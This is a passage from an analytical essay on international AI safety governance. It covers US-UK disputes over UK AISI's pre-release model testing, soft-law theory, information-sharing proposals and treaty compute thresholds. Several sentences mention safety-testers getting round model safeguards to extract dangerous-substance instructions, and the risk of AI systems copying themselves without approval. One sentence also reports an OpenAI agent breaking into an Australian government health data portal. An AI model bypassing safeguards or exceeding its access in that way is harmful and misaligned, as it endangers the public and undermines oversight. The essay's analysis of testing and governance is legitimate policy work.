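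The British government replied that it continued to work closely with Washington and with both companies, and that AI's risks "do not stop at national borders", according to Business Standard. The point about borders is the stronger one, because British hospitals use much of the same software as American ones and also need time to repair it. The assurance about the relationship is less convincing, because officials had been telling reporters for two weeks that they were worried, and ministers had good reason to play down a dispute they were trying to settle.

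The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham. He had met Trump in New York on 22 September, on a trip where he promoted UK AISI as a leader in AI safety and proposed a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". There is no evidence that Trump meant the request as an answer to Burnham, and the official said the policy already existed.

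It is unclear how long the policy had existed. UK AISI tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their releases, which seems to contradict the claim that the policy applied to every new model. Both could be true if American testers went first each time, as CAISI could have done under its own testing agreements with the two companies. In that case, the change in September was that Washington began to insist on this order.

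The link between the American request and Mythos 5.1 is also less certain than some reports suggest. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the reason Anthropic withheld the model. Politico wrote more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it may have come after the model's launch.

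According to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico report, OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose between refusing a long-standing British partner and annoying the White House. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful because Washington had forced it to switch off its newest products three months earlier, and it was preparing to go public within weeks.

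### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

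Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change, the Telegraph reported. In a speech in London the next day, he said Britain had worked closely with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Britain is not publicly known to have made any concession.

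The word "retain" suggests that Britain never lost its access, and ministers have never confirmed a general loss, but Bloomberg and Reuters both described the change as a reversal. The difference matters little for the future, but ministers can't explain exactly what access Britain regained without acknowledging that it lost some.

Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", but did not name the others. Argon is Google's model, whereas the American request reportedly concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement therefore shows that UK AISI had access to an important new model, but not that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing theirs.

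When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said people who rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models.

The White House does not seem to have published its new policy, and it is unclear whether UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1 or whether American authorities still test models first. If they do, the reversal may mean only that they have promised to leave the British enough time to run their own tests.

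### Who decides whether UK AISI gets a model

The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". A developer can end such a collaboration, or leave one model out of it, without giving a reason. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

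The developer's home government can also obstruct British testing. In June the United States used a legal order, and in September it apparently relied on a request. Requests don't bind companies, but after June both developers knew that an order might follow if they ignored a request.

Britain has no comparable means of pressure. The published terms of the 2024 memorandum give neither institute a right of access to any model, so Britain could complain that the United States was being a poor partner, but not that it had broken a promise.

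A British law would only partly help. In the Lords debate, one member said that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such launches in Britain. The minister did not dispute the account but preferred to leave regulation to each sector's regulator.

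A power to block the sale of untested models to British customers would give developers a reason to cooperate, but it couldn't make the United States license an export. If the US government forbade the test, Britain would have to choose between using the model untested and doing without it.

In the longer term, the government wants to make Britain less dependent. Its plans include £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for AI hardware. It hopes to gain bargaining power by developing technologies that other countries can't do without. This may work in time, but the plans gave Narayan little leverage in October.

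### Fragile, or quickly repaired?

These events may show that voluntary testing arrangements are fragile. The US government reportedly changed the terms of UK AISI's access through a request to two companies. No legislature voted on the change, and neither government had to withdraw from an agreement. The United States had suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal almost as easily in 2025, but that deal had a published clause to invoke.

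The documented harm to British testing was limited, however. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is publicly known to have missed. The wider system of voluntary access kept working. The institute tested OpenAI's most powerful model in the same period and was testing Google's by October.

The episode can instead be read as a sign that the arrangements are durable, because the two governments repaired the damage within weeks. The Politico and Telegraph reports were only 17 days apart. The administration changed course even while it was rejecting Burnham's proposals for global rules, so it may well have thought British testing served its own interests. CAISI has a much smaller budget than UK AISI, and developers benefit when a second team looks for faults before a launch.

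But 17 days understates the interruption. Almost six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's speech, which is a long time given how quickly new AI models come out. On 22 September alone, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It is unclear whether UK AISI had tested any of them before release, and a later change of policy can't make up for any tests it missed.

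Public accounts credit a minister's lobbying and a royal summit with resolving the dispute over access, not the 2024 memorandum or the channels between the two institutes. The episode is good evidence that Britain can still persuade the US government to listen. It is little evidence of whether the memorandum can withstand political pressure, because the memorandum never promised the disputed access.

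In October, the US and British governments were on good enough terms for Narayan to change the Americans' minds. That would be harder if the US again wanted to keep a dangerous new model to itself during a serious dispute with Britain, for example over the digital services tax.

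## Why these arrangements proceed in small steps

Most governments have kept their AI agreements as modest as the 2024 memorandum. Some reasons are practical, such as who owns the models, and would remain even if every government wanted closer cooperation. Others also apply to trade and environmental agreements, and political scientists have studied them for decades.

### What a minister can sign alone

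A minister can sign a memorandum as soon as officials agree on the text, without a vote in the legislature. Britain and the United States signed theirs five months after announcing their institutes. However, ministers can promise only what their departments already have the power and money to do. They can offer staff and testing methods, but they can't impose new duties on companies. The EU saves less time this way because the Commission takes even non-binding texts to the member states, whose ambassadors apparently rejected one draft in 2022.

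An agreement that depends only on ministers is also exposed to changes of government. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups with different access to American AI chips. The Trump administration rescinded it four months later. According to the Atlantic Council, the administration argued that the rule had held back American innovation, but did not emphasise what the rule meant for relations with Europe.

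This reversal happened to suit the EU, but partners who expect such changes have good reason not to rely on each other too much. If UK AISI closed its biology team because the Americans covered the subject, and a new US administration then ended that work, UK AISI might need years to rebuild the team.

### Other people's models and secrets

The institutes can't promise each other access or information that developers haven't granted them. Neither UK AISI nor its American partner can compel a company to hand over a model, so an institute that passes on a company's secrets risks losing access to that company's next model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that the company might also become less willing to work with the institute on standards. This is probably why the 2024 memorandum lets the institutes share information only as far as their contracts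 permit.

A law like the EU's reduces this dependence only for the government's own regulator, and confidentiality duties limit what that regulator can tell the British or US government.

The need for secrecy would limit sharing even if developers consented. A description of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would be useful to a terrorist as well as to a partner institute. UK AISI kept its own biology findings out of the 2024 joint reports.

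The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each government independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a given secret. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4 percent with two governments and 18 percent with ten, the Network's original size. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a government might reasonably trust one ally with a finding that it wouldn't share with the whole Network.

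### Unequal partners with different rules

The United States has less to gain than its partners from a mutual promise of access, because most leading developers are American and it can approach them at home. A binding promise would mainly restrict the United States, while giving its partners access they can't get any other way.

The diffusion rule shows how the host country can set terms alone. Even within the EU, it imposed stricter licensing on Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states than on some other members, although these six countries strongly supported American security policy. EU leaders feared this would undermine the single market, in which goods and services move freely between member states.

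Europe has some leverage of its own. The Dutch company ASML is the leading producer of the advanced lithography machines that chipmakers need, and the United States had to press the Netherlands to stop exporting them to China, as the Atlantic Council notes. But European governments do not seem to have used it to obtain AI models for testing.

The EU and the United States have few AI rules they could merge. The US federal government has no equivalent of the EU's legal requirements for general-purpose models, so a common rule would require the EU to weaken its law or Congress to pass one. The Trade and Technology Council finished a shared list of terms, which both sides could use without changing any law.

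### Why states choose soft law

Soft law is a broad term for international commitments that fall short of fully binding, enforceable rules. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, give an influential account of why states choose it. They grade agreements in three respects:

- **Obligation:** how far the parties have a legal duty to comply
- **Precision:** how exactly the text describes what they have to do
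- **Delegation:** how far a third party, such as a court, can interpret the rules and settle disputes

Hard law is high in obligation, precision and delegation, but an agreement can be soft in one respect and hard in another. The Network's July 2026 guidance is precise enough to recommend what share of test questions to hold back, yet it creates no obligation and delegates no authority. The published terms of the US-UK memorandum are just as weak on obligation and delegation, and most are less precise.

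Hard law makes promises more credible, because a state that breaks one damages its reputation and may face legal claims. But soft law is easier to agree on and leaves governments more control. The White House would be very unlikely to let a foreign judge decide whether an American company could release a model. Soft law also helps governments with different aims to compromise. In Leuven, the EU and the United States could both sign a promise to limit divergence "as appropriate" because each could decide for itself what was appropriate.

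Abbott and Snidal also argue that soft law helps states deal with uncertainty, which is probably its most important advantage for AI. Suppose two governments had signed a treaty in 2024 requiring a public warning about any model that solved half of the Cybench hacking challenges. No model in the joint tests reached that level, but models improved so quickly that the treaty would probably soon have required warnings about routine releases. Testers can correct a poor threshold in voluntary guidance at their next meeting. But a binding treaty can also include a revision procedure, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out hard law.

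Guzman (2003) gives another reason. States can make an agreement more credible by signing it as a treaty, monitoring compliance or requiring disputes to go to a third party, all of which make a breach more harmful to the state that commits it. This deters breaches, but when one happens anyway, that state loses reputation and its partner gains nothing from the loss. Two governments that expect occasional breaches may therefore both prefer a weaker agreement.

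If the memorandum had been a treaty with a right of access, the reported American request in September 2026 might have breached international law, and the two governments might have found it harder to settle the matter within weeks. But the White House might also never have made the request.

Some agreements need no enforcement because the states involved mainly want to do the same thing as each other, as Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law*. For example, two institutes that have both chosen to run their tests on Inspect gain nothing by secretly using something else.

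Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that this literature makes soft law sound too harmonious. When powerful states disagree, they may use a soft text to undermine a binding rule they dislike, or a binding rule to undermine a soft text. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. In such disputes, negotiators fight over voluntary wording almost as hard as they would over a treaty, and soft law loses some of its flexibility.

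This fits the negotiations over the Trade and Technology Council's voluntary AI roadmap, in which the EU insisted on protecting its "regulatory" activities.

### How many join and how much they commit to

Two governments can often promise each other more than twenty can. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) uses this trade-off to explain why many international organisations start with few members and admit others later.

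In a simplified example, five states negotiate over AI testing, and "depth" measures how much they commit to. Depth 1 might mean exchanging published reports, depth 5 running regular joint tests, and depth 9 blocking the release of any model that fails a partner's test. The states will accept commitments up to depths 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Any state can refuse to join, and all members must accept the same depth, so an agreement can be no deeper than the lowest limit among its members.

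| Members, by the most each will accept | Deepest agreement | Members × depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 15 |
| 7, 9 | 7 | 14 |

If all five states have to agree, they can go no further than exchanging reports, while the two most willing can agree on depth 7. Total commitment, roughly measured in the last column, is highest with three members, so leaving out reluctant states helps only up to a point.

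In the original model, members decide by a two-thirds majority. If all five states join, four must agree, and the greatest depth that four will accept is 3. If only the three keenest join, two votes are enough, and the group can reach a depth of 7. The trade-off between breadth and depth therefore remains under majority voting. But Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a state that loses such a vote can refuse to sign, so unanimity is the more realistic assumption for AI agreements.

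Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to accept the same depth. If each of the five states could commit up to its own limit, the total would be 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, and excluding the most reluctant state would only reduce that total by one. A larger membership can also deepen cooperation, because each state's concession helps to win concessions from more partners.

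The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is one of his examples. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals. It did not set the same level of commitment for all of them. A drawback of such flexibility is that a state hoping for a light commitment has a reason to hide how much it would accept.

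Evidence from trade suggests that the trade-off can appear even when members make different commitments. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, do not all charge the same tariffs. Yet Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* found that both institutions increased trade most when they had the fewest members. The paper used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, to estimate how much trade membership added. As more countries joined, the effect eventually became statistically insignificant. This doesn't prove that growth in membership caused the decline, because the countries that joined later may have had less to gain for other reasons.

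Only some AI commitments can differ between members. Kenya's ten fraud tasks for the Network did not reduce what Singapore or Britain contributed. But a common scoring method has to be the same for everyone, and a secret is only as safe as the least careful government that has it. The trade-off should therefore be weak when institutes pool their labour and strong when they agree on standards or share confidential findings.

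### What the five-state example leaves out

Above all, the example treats the five states as equally important. In AI, the state with the most capable developers may be the least willing to commit. Suppose the state with a limit of 1 hosts the developers of 80 of 100 leading models, and each of the other four hosts the developers of five. An agreement covers only models from its members' companies.

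| Members, by the most each will accept | Depth | Models covered | Depth × models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 7, 9 | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| The main host and any one other state | 1 | 85 | 85 |

The broadest and shallowest agreement now scores highest. Even a two-party agreement with the main host scores higher than any agreement without it. On these invented numbers, Britain would be right to value a modest arrangement with Washington above deeper ones with other middle powers. However, the calculation assumes that depth 7 is worth seven times as much as depth 1. If exchanging published reports achieves nothing, extending the exchange to every leading model doesn't help.

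How far the United States will cooperate also depends on the subject and on who is in office, so a single fixed limit describes it poorly. In 2024 it tested unreleased models with Britain, which goes further than the published terms of any agreement among the middle powers. In 2026 it rejected binding international rules on AI.

The example also leaves out companies and pressure between governments. A developer can refuse to provide a model that its government would like to share. The United States can make chip exports to the UAE depend on security measures, which may lead the UAE to accept more than it otherwise would.

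### What the institutes could share with the Network

Thurnherr considers what the British and American institutes, with their better access to developers, should share with the rest of the Network. Sharing could help members agree on standards, so companies would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. It could also build trust and spread the work among more institutes. The main risks are that developers stop trusting the institutes and that leaks help rivals or criminals.

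Under the proposed rule, the institutes should share information by default unless it could include a company's secrets or, if leaked, could help someone build more capable models or endanger national security. They should not give information of either kind to the Network for now, though they might still share it with a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually, according to domestic priorities.

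The table applies this rule to the paper's categories. Thurnherr discusses mainly the risks for the last three rows, so the benefits listed there are inferred.

| Information | Benefit of sharing | Risk | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from running an institute; research plans | New institutes grow faster; less duplicated work | Low | Share |
| Standards for testing | Better discussion of which models to test and how | Low | Share |
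| Standards for managing risk | More agreement on how likely and serious a risk is | Low | Share |
| Testing software such as Inspect | Partners can start testing sooner | Low | Share |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Easier to set up international reporting later | Low | Share |
| Unfinished research on safety and testing | Less duplicated work; more trust | May reveal ways to make models more capable | Case by case |
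| Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Governments can prepare | May give criminals a reason to seek access to a model | Case by case |
| Detailed testing methods | More institutes can run the tests | May help someone bring out dangerous abilities | Case by case |
| Test results, once the model is public | A common view of what the best models can do | May upset the developer | Case by case |
| Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Early warning if someone steals a model | May reveal weak points to other thieves | Not with the Network |
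| Test results before release | More time to prepare | May help commercial or foreign competitors | Not with the Network |
| Access to unreleased models | Partners can run their own tests | As above | Not with the Network |
| Model weights, training data and methods | Closer study of how a model works | As above, and more serious | Not with the Network |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. They are probably the clearest example of something to withhold from the Network, because testers can do most of their work without their own copy.

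The Network has so far worked mostly with low-risk information, such as shared software and testing guidance. Britain and Canada plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, which fits Thurnherr's suggestion that trusted allies could share information that should not go to the whole Network.

The rule is too strict in one respect, because either risk can block sharing however large the benefit. Suppose UK AISI finds that an unreleased model can break into software used in many hospitals. The full results could expose the developer's secrets and guide attackers. A short warning to update the software would reveal much less and could protect patients in every member country, but both the warning and the full results would count as pre-release test results. Thurnherr acknowledges that future work should divide the categories further, for example by subject and level of detail.

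Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", in which institutes rely on the same methods and repeat the same mistakes. The 2024 tests support this concern, because the two institutes' disagreement about o1 would have stayed hidden if they had used a single shared set of hacking challenges.

The proposal also depends on Britain's privileged position. Thurnherr noted that the two institutes might lose their information advantage, and in September 2026 Britain, like the Network's other foreign members, did not get a new Anthropic model.

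### What rivals could work on together

Rivals have the same worries about leaks and must also consider that a partner may use the work to harm them. They have sometimes cooperated anyway when they could share a safety measure without revealing much else. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without disclosing sensitive details of the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could similarly share a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves without human approval.

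They assess four areas of technical work on AI safety and consider verification and protocols less challenging for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Could it make a rival's AI more capable? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a partner misuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or computing power | Mostly no, if the checks cover only what both sides already know | Yes, for example if inspectors see a data centre's security systems | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
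| Protocols: written procedures and good practice | Hardly, since they record existing knowledge | Hardly, if they avoid national security topics | Indirectly, by shaping standards to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possibly, though other partners might notice | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | Yes, by using the computers for harmful work or hiding flaws in the software |
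| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Yes, if they include ways to improve a model's performance | Yes, on subjects such as hacking | Yes, if joint tests give it access to models |

Verification reveals less to the other side than evaluation does. An evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier would receive the model and a dataset and check only whether the developer had trained the model on that dataset. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries similarly let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

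Evaluations are riskier to share because a good testing method can also improve a model. Researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step. Testers use this instruction to measure what a model can do, and developers have built it into some products. A country that shares a similar discovery with a rival may help it catch up.

Verification may be less promising than its ranking suggests. The table shows serious risks in two of the three columns, and Bucknall and colleagues say methods for verifying the use of computing power are still at an early stage. They propose developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws, which would make sabotage harder, but an inspector could still notice how a data centre is protected. They also compare mainly the risks of each area and leave a full study of the benefits to others, so a safe form of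 cooperation may still achieve little.

Bucknall et al. reach conclusions similar to Thurnherr's. Both favour common standards and definitions of incidents, and both regard testing software such as Inspect as fairly safe to share. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, since Thurnherr is also one of Bucknall's co-authors.

Researchers in rival countries work together more than their governments do. In 2017, China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors.

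Bessent expects the American and Chinese governments to exchange "best practices" on testing, which could be fairly safe or quite dangerous for them, depending on what they share. Officials could agree on what records to keep of a test without helping each other build better models. Exchanging the prompts that get a model to write working attack software would be less safe.

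## Whether small steps lead to a comprehensive agreement

A comprehensive agreement on AI safety would have to bind the states where the leading developers are based, require those developers to have their models tested, and let someone check that they comply. No agreement in force does all of this. Observers disagree about whether the small agreements signed since 2023 make a comprehensive one more likely, hinder it, or already go as far as governments should.

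### Building up from what exists

In 2024, Belfield described how the testing institutes could lead to an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The institutes would start by evaluating frontier models and building up their Network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at the AI summits, monitor whether states comply, and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

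Belfield calls this path "incremental, iterative and moderate" and expects the early structures to create "their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". For example, a developer that must pass tests at home has a reason to want its foreign competitors to face the same tests.

Governments have largely taken the first two steps, but nothing has pushed them to take the third. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on the ethical development of AI, according to the Armenian site Mitk. The two countries' 2025 technology deal dropped the promise of a joint test. The EU and the United States let their Trade and Technology Council lapse after it had agreed on a list of terms.

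Supporters can point out that the testing methods have outlasted these setbacks. Testers in several countries still use Inspect, and the Network finished its first detailed guidance after dropping "safety" from its name. Commitments between governments have not grown in the same way.

Belfield's plan would also let states import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation, an incentive that the real agreements lack. Without a similar incentive, the pressure to close loopholes may be too weak. He thinks building the institutions could take decades even with the incentive in place.

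### How aviation regulators came to accept each other's certificates

Ursula von der Leyen's comparison with aviation in June 2026, which tportal also reported, is a good test of the step-by-step argument because the EU-US agreement on aviation safety grew out of narrower deals.

In 1929 the United States and Canada agreed to accept each other's airworthiness certificates for imported aircraft. These certificates confirm that an aircraft meets safety requirements. By the 1970s the United States had separate airworthiness agreements with Britain, France, West Germany and other European countries. In the 1990s it began to replace these with broader agreements that regulators could extend to subjects such as maintenance and flight simulators.

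European regulators had meanwhile been writing common requirements and working with the Americans to reduce the differences between the two sets of rules. The EU created its own aviation safety agency in 2002 and signed an agreement with the United States in 2008. The agreement took effect in 2011 and replaced most of the national ones. At first it covered the approval of designs and maintenance, and the two sides later added pilot licences and simulators.

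Recognition is still partial. Each regulator accepts the other's approval of many repairs and small design changes without a review, but when a manufacturer wants to sell a new airliner across the Atlantic, the importing regulator examines the features that are new or critical to safety.

So small agreements can widen, but in aviation they did not produce the worldwide treaty, the Chicago Convention, which governments had already signed in 1944. The Convention obliges its members to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if these meet minimum international standards. This lets a French airliner land in New York, but the Convention does not oblige the United States to accept France's approval of the design when an American airline wants to buy the aircraft. The bilateral agreements covered the acceptance of design approvals.

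The regulators also had legal powers at home before they recognised each other's work. AI lacks this condition and several others.

| What made recognition possible | Aviation | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled standards | Detailed design requirements, with an international minimum | Voluntary guidance on how to run and report tests |
| Regulators with legal power | Both sides can refuse to certify an aircraft or can ground it | The EU AI Office can restrict a model; the British and American testers can't |
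| Agreed tests | Both sides know what each test shows and what counts as a pass | No agreed score that makes a model safe enough |
| Balanced interests | Each side builds aircraft that the other buys | Most leading models outside China are American |

To certify a jet engine, for example, a manufacturer fires birds into it while it runs. The engine has to keep working or shut down safely, depending on the size of the bird, and regulators in Cologne and Washington interpret the result in much the same way. In 2024, by contrast, the British and American institutes could not agree on whether o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at hacking.

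Britain and Canada plan security standards "to enable recognition" of good practice, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. These standards come closest to the aviation model, but neither country yet issues a safety certificate for frontier models that the other could recognise.

The last row of the table may be the hardest to change. If Europe rejected American aircraft certificates, the United States could reject European certificates for Airbus planes. Europe has no AI industry of similar importance to bargain with.

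### Too little for the risk

In May 2024, 25 prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, argued in the journal Science that governments were doing far too little. One of them, Philip Torr, said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), "Now it is time to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments." The researchers wanted governments to require risk assessments with enforceable consequences, and developers to show that their systems could not cause harm.

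US AISI had a budget of $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion, or 670 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FDA oversees thousands of companies and only a handful of companies build frontier models. But the institute's budget was still about $10 million two years later, when the models were far more capable.

Some critics argue that small agreements take the place of a treaty. One objection is that no treaty was on offer, so without their 2024 memorandum Britain and the United States would most likely have had no agreement at all.

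However, a small agreement also gives a government something to lose. In September 2026 Britain did not sign an appeal for mandatory testing that 22 leaders launched at the United Nations. According to Mitk, a person familiar with the government's thinking said it wanted more international cooperation but worried that signing formal agreements at that stage could alienate the White House. Britain was also trying to secure its access to American models at the time. Nobody has shown that the need for access was why Britain did not sign, but a country that depends on voluntary access has a reason not to annoy the government that can obstruct that access.

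### What a treaty might require

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaties and similar agreements that researchers and campaigners have proposed since 2023. Most would apply once a developer uses more than a certain amount of computation to train a model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers).

Training computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It is also easier to monitor than a model's abilities, because large training runs need huge numbers of chips, which few companies can make.

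| Proposal | Oversight begins at | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | Above 10²⁴, only a multinational consortium may develop models |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | Above 10²³, only a joint laboratory may develop models; above 2.5 × 10²⁵, nobody may |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ FLOP | None mentioned |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ FLOP, or other signs of high capability | None mentioned |
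| Cass-Beggs and others | A judgement of risk instead of a number | Above "tolerable" risk, only a joint laboratory; above "unacceptable" risk, nobody until safeguards exist |

These thresholds are low. Belfield estimates that training GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent story, took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest threshold in the table would therefore have covered GPT-2. Bilge's ban would start at 25 percent more computation than GPT-4 needed, so it would probably outlaw most of today's leading models. The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't ban them.

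A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would be as capable as one that used to need 8 × 10²⁵, yet would escape oversight. To keep covering equally capable models, governments would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁴. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Other researchers think it may need to be revised every couple of months, which is very fast for a treaty body.

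Above the threshold, most proposals would require a developer to pass evaluations before it could continue training or release the model. They often also require the developer to protect the model against theft and manage risk within the company. Scholefield and colleagues propose that auditors check all three, supervised by an international network of AI safety institutes that could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The existing Network has a similar membership but cannot pause development, and its members have agreed on how to test models but not on when to stop a developer.

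It is also unclear what result should lead to a pause. UK AISI has itself warned that evaluations can't currently certify a model as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that can't answer questions about biology probably won't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. He wants tests that would convince policymakers of a danger, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

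Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is. In that case, a developer can carry on if governments have to prove danger, but has to stop, perhaps for years, if it must prove safety, because nobody yet knows how to prove it.

For verification, Belfield suggests that data centres report how they use their chips. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be running an undeclared training job. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Inspectors could later compare the reports with the chips on site.

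Belfield's proposal would work best while frontier models need enormous data centres. He acknowledges that his case would weaken if algorithms became much more efficient or developers could spread training over many small sites.

### The Council of Europe's binding convention

Governments have already written one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU, Norway and Israel were among those that signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, but China has not signed.

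The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must ensure, for example, that people can challenge a decision that relied on AI and significantly affected their rights. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses.

These duties apply to public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For other private companies, each government can either apply the same duties or address the risks by other means. This choice made the convention easier for the United States to accept, but it also lets members treat the same developer quite differently.

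The exemptions matter even more for frontier models:

- National defence is outside the convention.
- Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention therefore mostly does not cover models before they leave the developer's laboratory, although that is when UK AISI tries to test them. It also provides no international inspectors. Members report to a conference of the parties, and each sets up its own domestic oversight.

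The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence can enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not reached that number by late 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. The United States signed the convention under the Biden administration but is not bound by it unless it ratifies.

The convention shows that the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan can agree on a binding text about AI. But they reached agreement by leaving out much of what a treaty on frontier models would have to cover, and the American president at the time was more open to such agreements.

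### Leaving each state to control its own companies

The Trump administration does not want a treaty on frontier AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, "We want more growth and innovation around the world." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, added that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm", according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.

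There is a serious argument for leaving AI to existing national regulators. Those who regulate medicines, cars and banks already know what failure looks like in their own field. A new AI regulator would know less about each field, and if it delayed a useful medical system, the delay would harm patients. Voters also couldn't remove an international agency that regulated badly, as they can a government.

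All G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, the American text from the meeting. Under these non-binding principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official had announced beforehand that Washington would press for this. The leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at their summit in Florida in December.

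The main objection is that a government's control over its own companies does little for people elsewhere. Australians had no say in the safeguards on the OpenAI agent that broke into their government's health data portal.

The administration could reply that national control is fast. When it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, the company complied at once, whereas an international body would have had to arrange a meeting first. Companies can also act alone. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV.

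Speed helps in an emergency. But the June order also took the models away from allied governments, so foreigners can rely on American control only when it suits the United States.

Washington accepts some global texts, including the Carolina Principles. These principles are soft law, and they make it politically harder for other G20 members to propose a new regulator. This fits Shaffer and Pollack's argument that powerful states can use voluntary texts to prevent binding rules.

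### Countries outside the clubs

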